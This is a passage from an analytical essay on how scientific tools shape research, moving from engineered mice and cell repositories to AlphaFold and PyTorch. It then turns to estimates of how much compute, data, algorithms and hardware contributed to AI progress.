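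Murray and colleagues found that open access did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice. This counts against the strongest argument for DuPont's restrictions, which was that companies need such income to make developing tools worthwhile. However, the study may exaggerate the gain in research, because the control mice were partly substitutes for the treated ones. If a laboratory switched from knock-out mice to Cre-lox mice, citations would fall in the control group and rise in the treated group.

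Furman and Stern (2010), in *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants*, treated substitution more carefully. They studied biological resource centres, which store living material such as cell lines, check its identity and supply it to any scientist. Three collections of tumour and immune cells moved to the largest American centre for reasons unrelated to their scientific value. Two moved in the early 1980s because their institutes were short of money, and the third moved in 1994 because the scientist in charge changed jobs. Furman and Stern compared citations to 108 papers linked to these cells with citations to 108 similar papers from the same journals.

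In one version of the analysis, the papers linked to the collections already had 112 per cent more citations a year than the controls before the move, and their citations then rose by about 70 per cent. Anyone who compared the two groups only after the move would have found that the linked papers had about 3.6 times as many citations (2.12 × 1.7), and might have credited the centre with the whole difference.

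Across all versions, the estimated effect of the move ranges from 57 to 135 per cent. Furman and Stern got similar results without controls, using only differences in when the material moved. They also looked at closely related papers by the same scientists. If users had only switched from one cell line to another, citations to these papers should have fallen, but they rose too. Most of the extra citations came from papers that spanned several subjects, while citations from papers in a single subject fell slightly. Reliable material therefore seems to have changed both the amount and the kind of research people did.

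### AlphaFold and PyTorch

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is the closest parallel in AI to the Kinect. *The Role of AI in Facilitating Interdisciplinary Collaboration* (2025) used difference-in-differences, with 2019 as the base year, to estimate how AlphaFold affected structural biologists' tendency to work with computer scientists each year. The earlier trends were roughly parallel. The study found no significant effect in 2020, which is unsurprising because biologists could not run the new version themselves until 2021. The estimates declined from 2022 to 2024.

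The study attributes the decline to web versions and tutorials that made AlphaFold easy enough for biologists to use without a computer scientist. This is plausible, and it resembles the case of the Kinect, a device that replaced specialist programming. But the estimates would also fall if growing interest in AI led scientists in the comparison group to start working with computer scientists. In either case, the outcome measured is collaboration, which is weak evidence of whether biologists made more discoveries.

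PyTorch is a more awkward case because researchers could use it free of charge both before and after it changed hands. In September 2022 Meta, which had developed the library, handed it to a new foundation. *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists AMD, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Nvidia among the members of the foundation's first board. Comparing the periods before and after the transfer can't show how much AI research depends on PyTorch, though it could show whether other companies contribute more to a library once a competitor no longer owns it.

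Even the narrower question is hard to answer. The obvious control is TensorFlow, which Google continued to run, but researchers were already leaving it for PyTorch before Meta handed PyTorch over, so the trends were not parallel. ChatGPT appeared two months after the handover and brought a surge of interest in AI software. Meta also chose the date of the handover. The project kept its existing arrangements for technical decisions, so control changed less than the announcement might suggest.

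### Effects that the comparisons miss

Difference-in-differences measures how much more one group changed than another, so it misses any benefit that both groups share. Suppose a tool raises its users' output by 14 per cent, and non-users' output by 5 per cent because they read the users' papers. The estimated gain will be about 9 per cent. The more a tool's benefits spread, the more the method understates them, which is a serious drawback when studying enabling technologies.

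Competition causes the opposite error. If users and non-users each publish 100 papers a year, and the tool lets users win grants that would have gone to non-users, users' output might rise to 110 and non-users' fall to 90. The method gives an estimated gain of 20 papers, although the total hasn't changed.

People also move between subjects. When an expert on sound waves starts studying infant seizures with video, as one of the outsiders in the Kinect study did, seizure research gains effort that research on sound may lose. To measure a tool's effect on the direction of research, we would have to count papers in the subjects people left as well as those they joined. Studies of newcomers rarely do this, so they can make a tool seem only to broaden research when it also draws people away from other problems.

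These studies also favour tools whose benefits appear soon after adoption. Furman and Teodoridis point out that researchers could use the Kinect with hardly any adjustment. A similar study of electric motors, covering the four years after a factory bought its first one, would have missed the larger gains that came later from redesigning the building.

The hardest tools to study are those that everyone adopts at once. *AlphaFold two years on* (2024) reports that AlphaFold's public database grew from 360,000 predicted structures to 214 million in 2022 and has had 1.34 million visitors from more than 190 countries. A structural biologist who has never used it is now unusual and probably differs from other biologists in many ways, so it is hard to isolate AlphaFold's effect by comparing them. Programmers who have never used a language model present the same problem.

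One way around this is to use researchers' work before the tool arrived to compare those who had more to gain from it with those who had less. For AlphaFold, that could mean comparing research on proteins whose structures were unknown in 2020 with research on those whose structures were already in public databases. Nobody can enter the first group by becoming more productive. But AlphaFold also helped people who studied well-known proteins, for example by predicting how they bind to less familiar ones, so the comparison would still understate its total effect.

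## Measuring how much compute, data and algorithms contributed to AI progress

Once every laboratory has adopted a technique, researchers can no longer compare users with non-users. AI researchers can instead run an ablation, in which they train the same model again with that one component removed or reverted to see how much it contributed.

The usual measure is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a technique cuts the training compute needed for a given performance. If a model needs 10²¹ operations to reach a certain score with the technique and 3 × 10²¹ without it, the gain is 3. This is the same kind of ratio as in the graphics-chip example, but it compares amounts of computing power instead of prices.

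The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the performance level you choose. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) reports that the compute needed to train an image classifier to 60 per cent accuracy halves every 7.7 months, but about every three weeks for 88 per cent accuracy. Probably only a few recent models had reached the higher level, so one efficient new model could make the trend look very steep.

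### The 22,000-fold estimate

Much of the later debate starts from an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They analysed 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted an equation for the loss *L*, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. Slightly simplified, it is

$$L=\frac{A}{(N\,e^{gt})^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{(D\,e^{ht})^{\beta}}$$

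*N* and *D* are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, *t* is time in years, and *A*, *B*, α and β are constants. The equation treats better algorithms as if they increased *N* at rate *g* and *D* at rate *h*. Since training compute is proportional to *N* times *D*, the compute needed for a given loss falls at rate *g* + *h*.

Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Pooling the ten best versions of the equation they fitted gave a halving time of 7.8 months. They extrapolated a total gain of about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023, though later papers often quote this figure as covering 2012 to 2023.

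A 22,000-fold gain takes only 14.4 halvings, so small changes in the halving time have large effects on the gain. Over the same nine years or so, a halving time of 14.3 months would give a gain of about 230-fold, and one of 4.5 months about 34 million-fold.

Ho and colleagues called their extrapolation naive. They never observed a gain of even 10,000-fold in their data, and they warned that some techniques might help only large models. They also estimated that training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so compute contributed more than algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for 58 per cent of the total, since its million-fold growth is six factors of ten and the 22,000-fold gain from algorithms is 4.3.

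*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) points out that the equation wrongly assumes every laboratory has equally good algorithms in a given year. Laboratories also decide how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their algorithms work, which can bias the estimate in either direction. If the laboratories with the best algorithms also use the most data, the equation attributes to data some of the progress that came from algorithms, and so underestimates algorithmic progress. But a laboratory with very good algorithms may be able to outperform others with a modest dataset, and then the equation overestimates algorithmic progress. Whitfill simulated both cases with a true rate of 45 per cent a year and got estimates of 16.5 per cent in the first and 93 per cent in the second.

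Some evidence suggests that Ho and colleagues' estimated rate was too high. In experiments that hold algorithms fixed, β, which measures how much extra data helps, is about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues got about 0.04. Because *h* is the rate at which the data term shrinks divided by β, a β nine times too small makes *h* nine times too large.

That factor of nine applies to the rate of progress, which compounds, so it changes the total gain by much more than nine times. If progress were nine times slower than estimated, the halving time would be about six years and the total gain would be about 3-fold instead of 22,000-fold. That is too low to be believable, because experiments find a larger gain from the Transformer alone. Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first pass and says the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Still, Anson Ho, writing in February 2026 for the research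 group Epoch AI, called the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper.

### Reverting components one at a time and together

Whitfill's suggested remedy is to run experiments, in which researchers choose the algorithms and the compute themselves. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, did this with a modern Transformer of only 3.6 million parameters. They changed one component at a time and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss:

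| Component | Newer version | Older version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the network rescales its numbers to keep them stable | Before each operation | After each operation | 1.87× |
| Rule for updating the parameters | AdamW | Plain gradient descent (SGD) | 1.67× |
| How the network represents word order | Rotary encoding | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| Function applied inside each layer | SwiGLU | GeLU | 1.17× |
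| Schedule for the size of the updates | Cosine | Earlier schedules | Under 1.05× |

Reverting several components together increased the compute needed by less than the gains measured for each component alone would predict. Those gains imply that a model with four older components would need 3.55 times as much compute, but it needed only 1.33 times as much. For the whole step from an LSTM to the modern Transformer, multiplying the separate gains predicts 21.7×, but the measured gain was 7.9×. These measurements come from lines fitted to many training runs. Individual runs give 2.7× for the four components and 5.9× for the whole step, so the size of the shortfall is uncertain, but both methods show one.

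Removing a newer component from a modern Transformer does more damage than introducing it did good, because engineers have adjusted the other parts to work with it. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Ford Model T engine into a modern car, where it might perform worse than it did in the original. Multiplying the gains measured by single ablations therefore probably gives too high an estimate of the total gain.

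Even 21.7× is about a thousand times smaller than 22,000×. Gundlach and colleagues add rough estimates from other papers for techniques they couldn't test at this size, and the total is still less than 100×.

### Gains that grow with compute

Their explanation for the gap is that the most important techniques are scale-dependent, meaning that their compute-equivalent gain changes with the amount of training compute. To see what this does to a measurement, suppose a new technique's gain is

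$$f(C)=\left(\frac{C}{C_0}\right)^{0.2}$$

where *C* is the compute used to train the new model and *C*₀ is the amount at which the new technique merely equals the old one. At 100,000 times *C*₀, the gain is 10. If the compute behind leading models grows 4.1-fold a year, the rate that Gundlach and colleagues use, this takes about eight years. Someone who compared each year's models with the old technique would report algorithmic progress of 33 per cent a year, although nobody had had a new idea since the first year.

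*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) traces the mistake to the usual way of measuring algorithmic progress, which attributes to algorithms any improvement that extra compute does not explain, much as economists measure productivity. This assumes that capability equals *A* × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. As an extreme alternative, the paper considers min(*A*, *T*) × *T*. If *T* stays at 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 still raises capability tenfold, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing unless *T* also rises.

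The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM does seem to grow with compute. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes and fitted the curve

$$L-1.9=a\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where 1.9 is the loss that remains however good the model is, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Dividing one by the other and subtracting 1 gives 0.39, so every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its lead by 10^0.39, or about 2.4. The lead was 7.9× at the loss they used for the ablations and 29× at a lower loss. At the compute levels of 2017, they put it at about 77×.

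By contrast, the exponent for a Transformer with the four older components was 0.089, almost the same as for the modern one. Replacing those components therefore helps by roughly the same factor at any size. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives another example, layer normalization, which is a method for keeping a network's numbers stable. It sped up the small networks of 2016, and many models still use it.

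When an algorithm's advantage depends on scale, more computing power can change the direction of research as well as its pace. As computing power grew, Transformers became increasingly efficient relative to LSTMs, which gave researchers a growing reason to switch. A laboratory with a small budget would have had much less reason to switch, and might have tested a small Transformer and thought it only modestly useful.

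The other scale-dependent change concerns how to divide compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most extra compute into a larger model. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained a model called Chinchilla, found that the model and the text should grow at the same rate. By Gundlach and colleagues' formulas, a training run of 1.3 × 10²² operations would use about 50 billion parameters and 43 billion tokens under the older rule, and about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens under the newer one. The two rules perform about equally well at 10²⁰ operations, but switching to the newer one is equivalent to multiplying compute by 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² operations and by about 7 at 10²³.

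Gundlach and colleagues combined these results to reconstruct the total gain at the compute levels of 2023. Gains multiply, so their shares of the total have to be worked out from logarithms, which add:

| Source of the gain | Gain | Logarithm (base 10) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers | 352× | 2.55 | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7× | 0.57 | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6× | 0.41 | 12% |
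| Total | 3,360× | 3.53 | 100% |

The first two rows together make up 88 per cent. Most of the last row is a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token. Gundlach and colleagues took that factor from other papers and assumed it was constant. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that found larger gains, 7× at 10²² operations and 20× at 10²⁰. In both studies the gain grew with compute, so even more of the total may be scale-dependent than the table shows.

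This reconstruction's weakness is that it relies on small models. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters and the largest LSTM 20.5 million, and the 352× figure comes from extrapolating the fitted lines across about five orders of magnitude of compute. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25 per cent in either direction while holding the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed. The total ranged from 485× to 35,860×, and the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the total.

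The experiments might also overstate or understate the Transformer's lead. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. But the models read passages of only 128 tokens, and Transformers probably have a greater advantage on long texts. I trust the finding that the lead grows with compute much more than the figure of 352×.

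The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. When mixture-of-experts Transformers are trained with more compute each year, their efficiency grows by about 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs, but not at all relative to ordinary Transformers if their advantage over these is assumed to be a constant factor of 2. Forethought makes a similar point about compute, using figures from an earlier version of the paper. Those figures give a total gain of 21,400× from 2017 to 2025, but the gain would have been only 155× if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations.

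### Better data or better model recipes

The reconstructed 3,360× is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000×, and better training data may account for part of the difference. Ho and colleagues could not separate the effect of better data from that of better algorithms, because both let a model learn more from the same number of tokens.

Beren Millidge has argued that most of what people call algorithmic progress is data progress, and Epoch AI considers his argument the best case for this view. Developers used to train models on largely unfiltered web pages, but they now use heavily processed text, much of it written by other AI systems and aimed at the tasks they want the model to do well. A recent model can therefore have almost the same design as one from two years earlier and perform far better. Spending on data is more limited evidence for this view. Surge AI, a company that supplies training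 data, had revenue of more than $1 billion, but this shows only that laboratories think data is valuable, and they spend even more on chips.

In September 2026 researchers published a direct test. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one openly published model recipe (the architecture, optimizer and training settings) and one public dataset. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to, to UltraFineWeb, which is far larger and more carefully filtered. The researchers then trained models using combinations of these recipes and datasets and scored them on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

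At 10¹⁹ operations, switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and changing the recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Changing both reduced it by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years, which is well short of the 44 obtained by multiplying the separate savings. The ablations showed much the same shortfall. The researchers nevertheless describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent, because adding a recipe effect to a dataset effect explains 88 per cent of the variation in test scores. That may describe the scores fairly, but it doesn't justify multiplying the compute savings.

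They also warn against concluding that work on models mattered less. In their view, better recipes mainly helped by making larger training runs possible. Long runs on many chips tend to become unstable or run out of memory, and much of the work on recipes went into preventing this. A comparison at 10¹⁹ operations doesn't measure that benefit, because even the 2019 recipe works for a run of that size.

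Better data may also help small models more than large ones, because large models have more capacity to absorb useless text. Forethought cites a paper that found filtering helps at low compute but hurts at high enough compute, because it removes text the model could have learned from. The measured benefit of better data also depends on the tests. The Pile, a dataset that includes scientific papers, computer code and patents, did worse than OpenWebText, probably because the tests are mostly ordinary English prose. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison at 10²⁰ to 10²² operations in which most older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another.

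### How much compute explains at the frontier

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, went back to observational data, but allowed for differences between companies. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Their regression is

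$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y}=\beta_0+\beta_c\log_{10}c+\delta_t+\nu_j+\varepsilon$$

Here *y* is the score, *c* is training compute, δ is the effect of the release period, ν is the effect of the company and ε is whatever is left over for the individual model. The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score, which keeps predictions between 0 and 100 per cent.

The compute-equivalent gain for any of these effects is 10 raised to the power of the effect divided by β_c. For shared progress (improvements available to everyone), δ was 0.692 and β_c was 0.789, so the gain between the first period and the last was 10^(0.692/0.789), or 7.5×. The effect for the middle period was already 0.702, so the regression shows no further shared progress after about mid-2024, though the margins of error are wide.

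The best model in the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2 per cent, and the best in the last was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6 per cent. GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute. The regression divides the improvement as follows:

| Source | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Company | +0.3 |
| Individual model | −1.3 |
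| Total (after rounding) | +2.5 |

Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80 to 90 per cent of performance differences at the frontier. Across all 809 models, it explains only 32 per cent of the variation, because those models differ in many other ways.

The frontier result depends on some uncertain numbers. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute, so the figure is a website's unofficial estimate. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the models whose figures came from that site, and compute was still the main factor. A bigger concern is that β_c falls to 0.467 when they use only the 61 larger models from major developers. With that value, 5,000 times as much compute adds about 1.7 to the log-odds instead of 2.9. Shared progress adds 0.799 in those models, a gain of about 50× by the same formula. Compute still contributes more than shared progress,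 but by a much smaller margin.

Compute efficiency varies surprisingly widely among models from the same company. After allowing for release period, a major developer's models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as effectively as those at the 10th. Some of this gap reflects deliberate choices, such as tuning a model for particular tasks, and some must come from error in the compute figures.

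Better techniques matter more below the frontier. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15 per cent on MMLU-Pro, after correcting for guessing, fell 50-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates the rate of this kind of progress at several levels of capability. The median rate was 16× a year and a weighted average was about 60×, so the result depends heavily on the method of averaging.

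These catch-up figures partly reflect distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the larger model's performance with 3 per cent of its training compute. The 3 per cent excludes the compute used to train the larger model, which distillation requires. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing capabilities, so it is weak evidence of how fast the best models would improve without more compute.

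### Why the studies give different shares

The studies can all be roughly right, because they vary different things and hold different things fixed:

| Study | What varies | What stays fixed | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Model design and compute | Dataset | 88% of the gain comes from two scale-dependent changes |
| Recipes and datasets, 2019–2025 | Recipe and dataset | Compute, when comparing gains | 12.0× from data, 3.7× from recipes |
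| Mertens and colleagues | Compute, date and company | Nothing directly; the regression adjusts for each | 80–90% of frontier differences come from compute |

The last two rows leave out the Transformer's largest contribution because the 2019 recipe was already a Transformer, as were nearly all the leading models after 2022. In the regression, the benefit of a design that uses compute well counts as a benefit of compute. By Gundlach and colleagues' fitted exponents, an LSTM would have needed about 140,000 times more compute to reduce its loss by the same proportion as a Transformer does with 5,000 times more.

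When two factors strengthen each other, their shares depend on the order in which you count them. Suppose compute grows a million-fold, and a new design is worth 6× at the old scale and 350× at the new one. Together they produce a 350-million-fold gain. If you introduce the design first, it gets credit for 6× and compute for the remaining factor of about 58 million. If you increase compute first, it gets credit for a factor of one million and the design for 350×. Ho et al. and Mertens et al. both use Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over the possible orders. Here, averaging the logarithms of 6 and 350 would credit the design with about 46×.

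An average is a reasonable way to divide credit, but a counterfactual estimate has to start from the 350× gain at the scale people were using and then allow for the next-best alternative.

Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and a small open project called nanochat matched it seven years later for $73, about 600 times less. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that this reduction could combine 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from software that uses the chips more fully and 8× from better data. These factors are guesses chosen to fit the total, but comparing costs does capture savings that counting operations misses. FlashAttention, for example, computes attention while moving less data in and out of memory. It saves time and energy without reducing the number of operations, so its compute-equivalent gain is close to 1.

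### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

None of these studies covers reinforcement learning well. In this method, which follows the initial training on text (pretraining), a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Developers use it to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models because they had no data on the compute used for reasoning, and the other studies cover only pretraining.

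In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg roughly estimated the gain from reasoning models by calculating how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, the first reasoning model. They fitted a curve relating the test scores of OpenAI's earlier models to their pretraining compute, which gave a gain of about 9× on a set of difficult science questions. Other tests and models gave gains between 1× and 100×, with a central estimate of about 10×.

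Ho and Berg compared versions of Anthropic's Claude with and without extended thinking, and attributed about half of the gain to the training and half to the longer thinking. If the total gain is 10×, each contributed about 3×, because the gains multiply. The longer thinking made Claude's answers 10 to 20 times longer, which takes extra compute every time someone uses the model. A compute-equivalent gain based on training compute leaves this out. The estimate also relies on guesses about which ordinary model each reasoning model came from.

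The closest thing to a large ablation study of reinforcement learning is *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), which used more than 400,000 hours of graphics-chip time. It fitted an S-shaped curve, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) gives as

$$r=r_0+\frac{A-r_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

*r* is the success rate after *C* units of compute, *r*₀ is the starting rate, *A* is the ceiling, *C*_mid is the compute needed for half the possible improvement, and *B* sets how sharply the curve rises. Many design details changed only how quickly a model approached its ceiling, but some recipes had different ceilings.

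The compute-equivalent gain is hard to use when two methods have different ceilings, because it changes with the performance level at which they are compared. Suppose both methods start at 20 per cent, with *B* equal to 1 and *C*_mid equal to 1,000 hours, but the first has a ceiling of 60 per cent and the second a ceiling of 50 per cent. The first reaches 40 per cent in 1,000 hours and the second takes 2,000, so the gain is 2×. At 45 per cent the gain is 3×, and at 49 per cent it is 11×. At 55 per cent it is undefined, because the second method cannot reach that level.

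The results of reinforcement learning also depend on pretraining. In the same experiments, a larger mixture-of-experts model used one sixth as much reinforcement-learning compute to match the performance of an 8-billion-parameter model. Some of what looks like progress in reinforcement learning may therefore come from better or larger starting models.

Newer estimates don't settle how efficient reinforcement learning is. The philosopher Toby Ord compared two charts that OpenAI published with o1. On a mathematics test, 100 times more thinking raised the score from about 20 to 80 per cent, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. The second line is about half as steep, so matching the first gain would take about 10,000 (100²) times more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI responds in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that this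 estimate relies on slopes read from a few points on charts without numbers on the horizontal axis. It adds that one published method improves more than twice as steeply as another, so the early charts may not be a good guide to current methods.

There is indirect evidence that reinforcement learning has made a large difference. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best models improved by about 8 points a year on its capabilities index before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. The speedup began roughly when reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds it mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers and reward correct ones. We would expect this pattern if reinforcement learning was responsible, and it suggests a change in direction as well as pace. But laboratories were also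 spending more on data and chips for these subjects, which may explain some of the speedup.

Anson Ho's best guess in February 2026, covering all stages of training, was that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about 10-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. Nobody yet knows how much of that fall depends on scale. Forethought suspects that the gains from reinforcement learning do, because a model has to succeed at a task occasionally before training can strengthen the successes, and small models stop improving much sooner. An ablation on a 30-million-parameter model could therefore show no benefit from such a technique.

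## How chips, software and benchmarks favour some research directions

Ablations can only compare methods that someone has developed well enough to test, and the available tools affect which methods reach that stage. Suppose a new chip makes experiments with one method ten times cheaper. Researchers on fixed budgets will run more of them, and each experiment produces code, students who know the method, and settings known to work, all of which make the next one easier. When chipmakers plan their next product, most of their customers are using that method, so engineers design the new chip for it, which increases its cost advantage and starts the cycle again.

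A cheap tool can also broaden research, as the Kinect did. The narrowing cycle depends on toolmakers responding to what researchers do, but Microsoft had designed the Kinect for games. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) suggests that researchers can use this response to their advantage by writing algorithms for new kinds of chip before the chips are widely available, which gives manufacturers more reason to make them.

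### Arthur's model of lock-in

Lock-in is a state in which past investment makes an approach hard to leave even if another might be better. W. Brian Arthur gave the standard model of it in a 1989 paper on competing technologies. People arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between technologies A and B. Some naturally prefer A and some prefer B, but everyone also gains from joining earlier users, because a popular technology has more software and more people who know how to use it. A newcomer chooses A if

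$$a+r\,n_A>b+r\,n_B$$

where *a* and *b* are what the two technologies are worth to that person with no other users, *n*_A and *n*_B are the numbers of earlier users, and *r* is the benefit from each of them.

Suppose *r* is 1, half the newcomers value A at 5 more than B, and the other half value B at 5 more than A. Once A leads by six users, even people who prefer B choose A, and B never gets another user. The same happens in reverse if B gets six users ahead. Now suppose A is better for everyone by some fixed amount:

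| A's extra value to everyone | Lead that locks in A | Lead that locks in B | Chance that A wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 50% |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 67% |
| 4 | 2 | 10 | 83% |
| 6 | None needed | Impossible | 100% |

The better technology usually wins, but in the second row, where A is better by 2, it loses a third of the time. If B starts with four users, perhaps because existing chips suit it, A's chance of winning falls from 67 to 33 per cent. If A is better by 6, everyone chooses it from the start, so luck doesn't affect the result.

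The worse technology can also win without luck. Suppose A is worth 10 to its first user and 1 more for each earlier user, while B is worth 4 to its first user and 3 more for each earlier user. Everyone chooses A, although B would have been better from the fifth user onwards if the earlier users had chosen it. A method that works poorly on small computers but improves quickly with scale is in much the same position as B.

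In the model, the benefit of joining the majority never runs out, and no company will accept a few years of losses on the less popular technology. Large AI companies can afford such losses, so lock-in should be weaker in AI than in the model.

### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) says an idea wins the lottery if it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. An early loser was Charles Babbage's analytical engine of 1837, a design for a programmable computer. Babbage never built it, partly because its parts were hard to make precisely enough, and engineers had to rediscover its main principles a century later.

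Hooker's main example is neural networks. By the 1960s researchers had invented backpropagation, which trains a network using the chain rule, and by 1988 they had reinvented it twice. They also had convolutional networks for images by the 1980s. But ordinary processors moved data to and from memory through a single narrow channel, which made the matrix multiplications in a deep network very slow. Engineers designed most of the special AI machines of the 1980s for logic programs in languages such as LISP and Prolog, which most AI students had to learn. Neural network researchers mostly had to write low-level code. Graphics chips later solved the speed problem. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later, according to Hooker, another team did the same task with four graphics chips.

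As a rough estimate, the wrong hardware probably delayed neural networks by less than ten years. Hooker estimates that microprocessor performance rose about a thousandfold between 1980 and 2010, or tenfold every ten years. At that rate, a chip ten times better suited to neural networks would have given researchers the computing power of 2010 in about 2000. But they would probably still have had to wait for data, because ImageNet dates from 2009 and its photographs came from a web that hardly existed a decade earlier.

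The same history shows that an approach can recover after losing the hardware lottery. In the 1980s symbolic AI had programming languages and machines suited to it, and most of the mainstream research, but it still lost its lead. Hooker thinks new ideas have a harder time now that chips are more specialised. When she wrote, a new chip typically cost $30–80 million and took two to three years to develop, and it made commercial sense only if it would be used for more than three years. Chipmakers therefore designed chips for methods that already had customers.

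She also admits that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware. The hardware lottery explains why a good idea might fail, but most failed ideas probably weren't good, and the essay offers no way to identify the ones that were.

### Unusual designs and software that doesn't transfer

Barham and Isard (2019) give a more detailed example in *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut*. They worked on capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to track how an object's parts fit together. Software for AI chips relies on kernels, small programs that engineers tune for one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. Capsule networks need operations that had no dedicated kernel.

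They ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but badly on graphics chips. The best solution Barham and Isard found was to assemble the operation from existing kernels, which meant copying about a hundred times as much data as necessary. Barham and Isard also tried tools that generate new kernels automatically, but in one test, the kernel generated for a standard image operation was still eight times too slow after an hour's search.

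This is good evidence that unusual designs take more effort to try, though it doesn't show that capsule networks would have succeeded with better kernels. Attention had a milder version of the same problem until FlashAttention fixed it in 2022. By then so many people were using Transformers that a faster kernel was obviously worth writing. An unpopular design has to show good results before anyone writes a fast kernel for it.

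Mince, Dinh and colleagues (2023), in *The Grand Illusion*, measured how well software moves between chips. They took about 65 functions from each of three AI libraries, including the 20 most used, and ran each library's own tests on a graphics chip and on a TPU, Google's specialised AI chip. The table gives the share of functions that failed at least some of their tests:

| Library | Failed on graphics chip | Failed on TPU |
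|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% |
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% |
| JAX | 2% | 3% |

Popular functions did no better, with 46 per cent of PyTorch's 20 most used failing on the TPU. A newer graphics chip had almost the same failure rates as an older one, so better hardware was not solving the problem. A program needs every function it calls to work, so a whole project is more likely to have problems than a single function is.

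Speed varied even more. Of the PyTorch functions that worked on both chips, 81 per cent ran more than ten times slower on the TPU. With JAX, which Google designed with TPUs in mind, 92 per cent of functions ran faster on the TPU.

These slowdowns probably exaggerate how much a real project would be delayed. One PyTorch sorting function took 0.16 milliseconds on the graphics chip and 948 milliseconds on the TPU, about 6,000 times as long. Most of that time probably went into preparing the operation for the chip, which a long training run would do only once. A standard image operation took only 1.5 times as long on the TPU. The failures are more serious evidence, because a researcher has to rewrite the code before finding out whether the idea works.

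### How benchmarks helped deep learning

Unlike chips and software, benchmarks affect the direction of research by setting the standard for success. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), the American military's research agency, DARPA, had the money and authority to make benchmark contests the norm after AI funding collapsed in the 1980s.

*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) uses interviews, archives and computational analysis to argue that benchmark contests prepared the way for deep learning. Previously, rival camps had different theories of how to build a thinking machine and no agreed way to choose between them. The contests scored only predictive accuracy, so a method got no credit for being easy to explain, cheap to run or consistent with a theory. This favoured statistical methods, and eventually deep learning most of all, because researchers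 could keep raising its accuracy by adding data and computing power.

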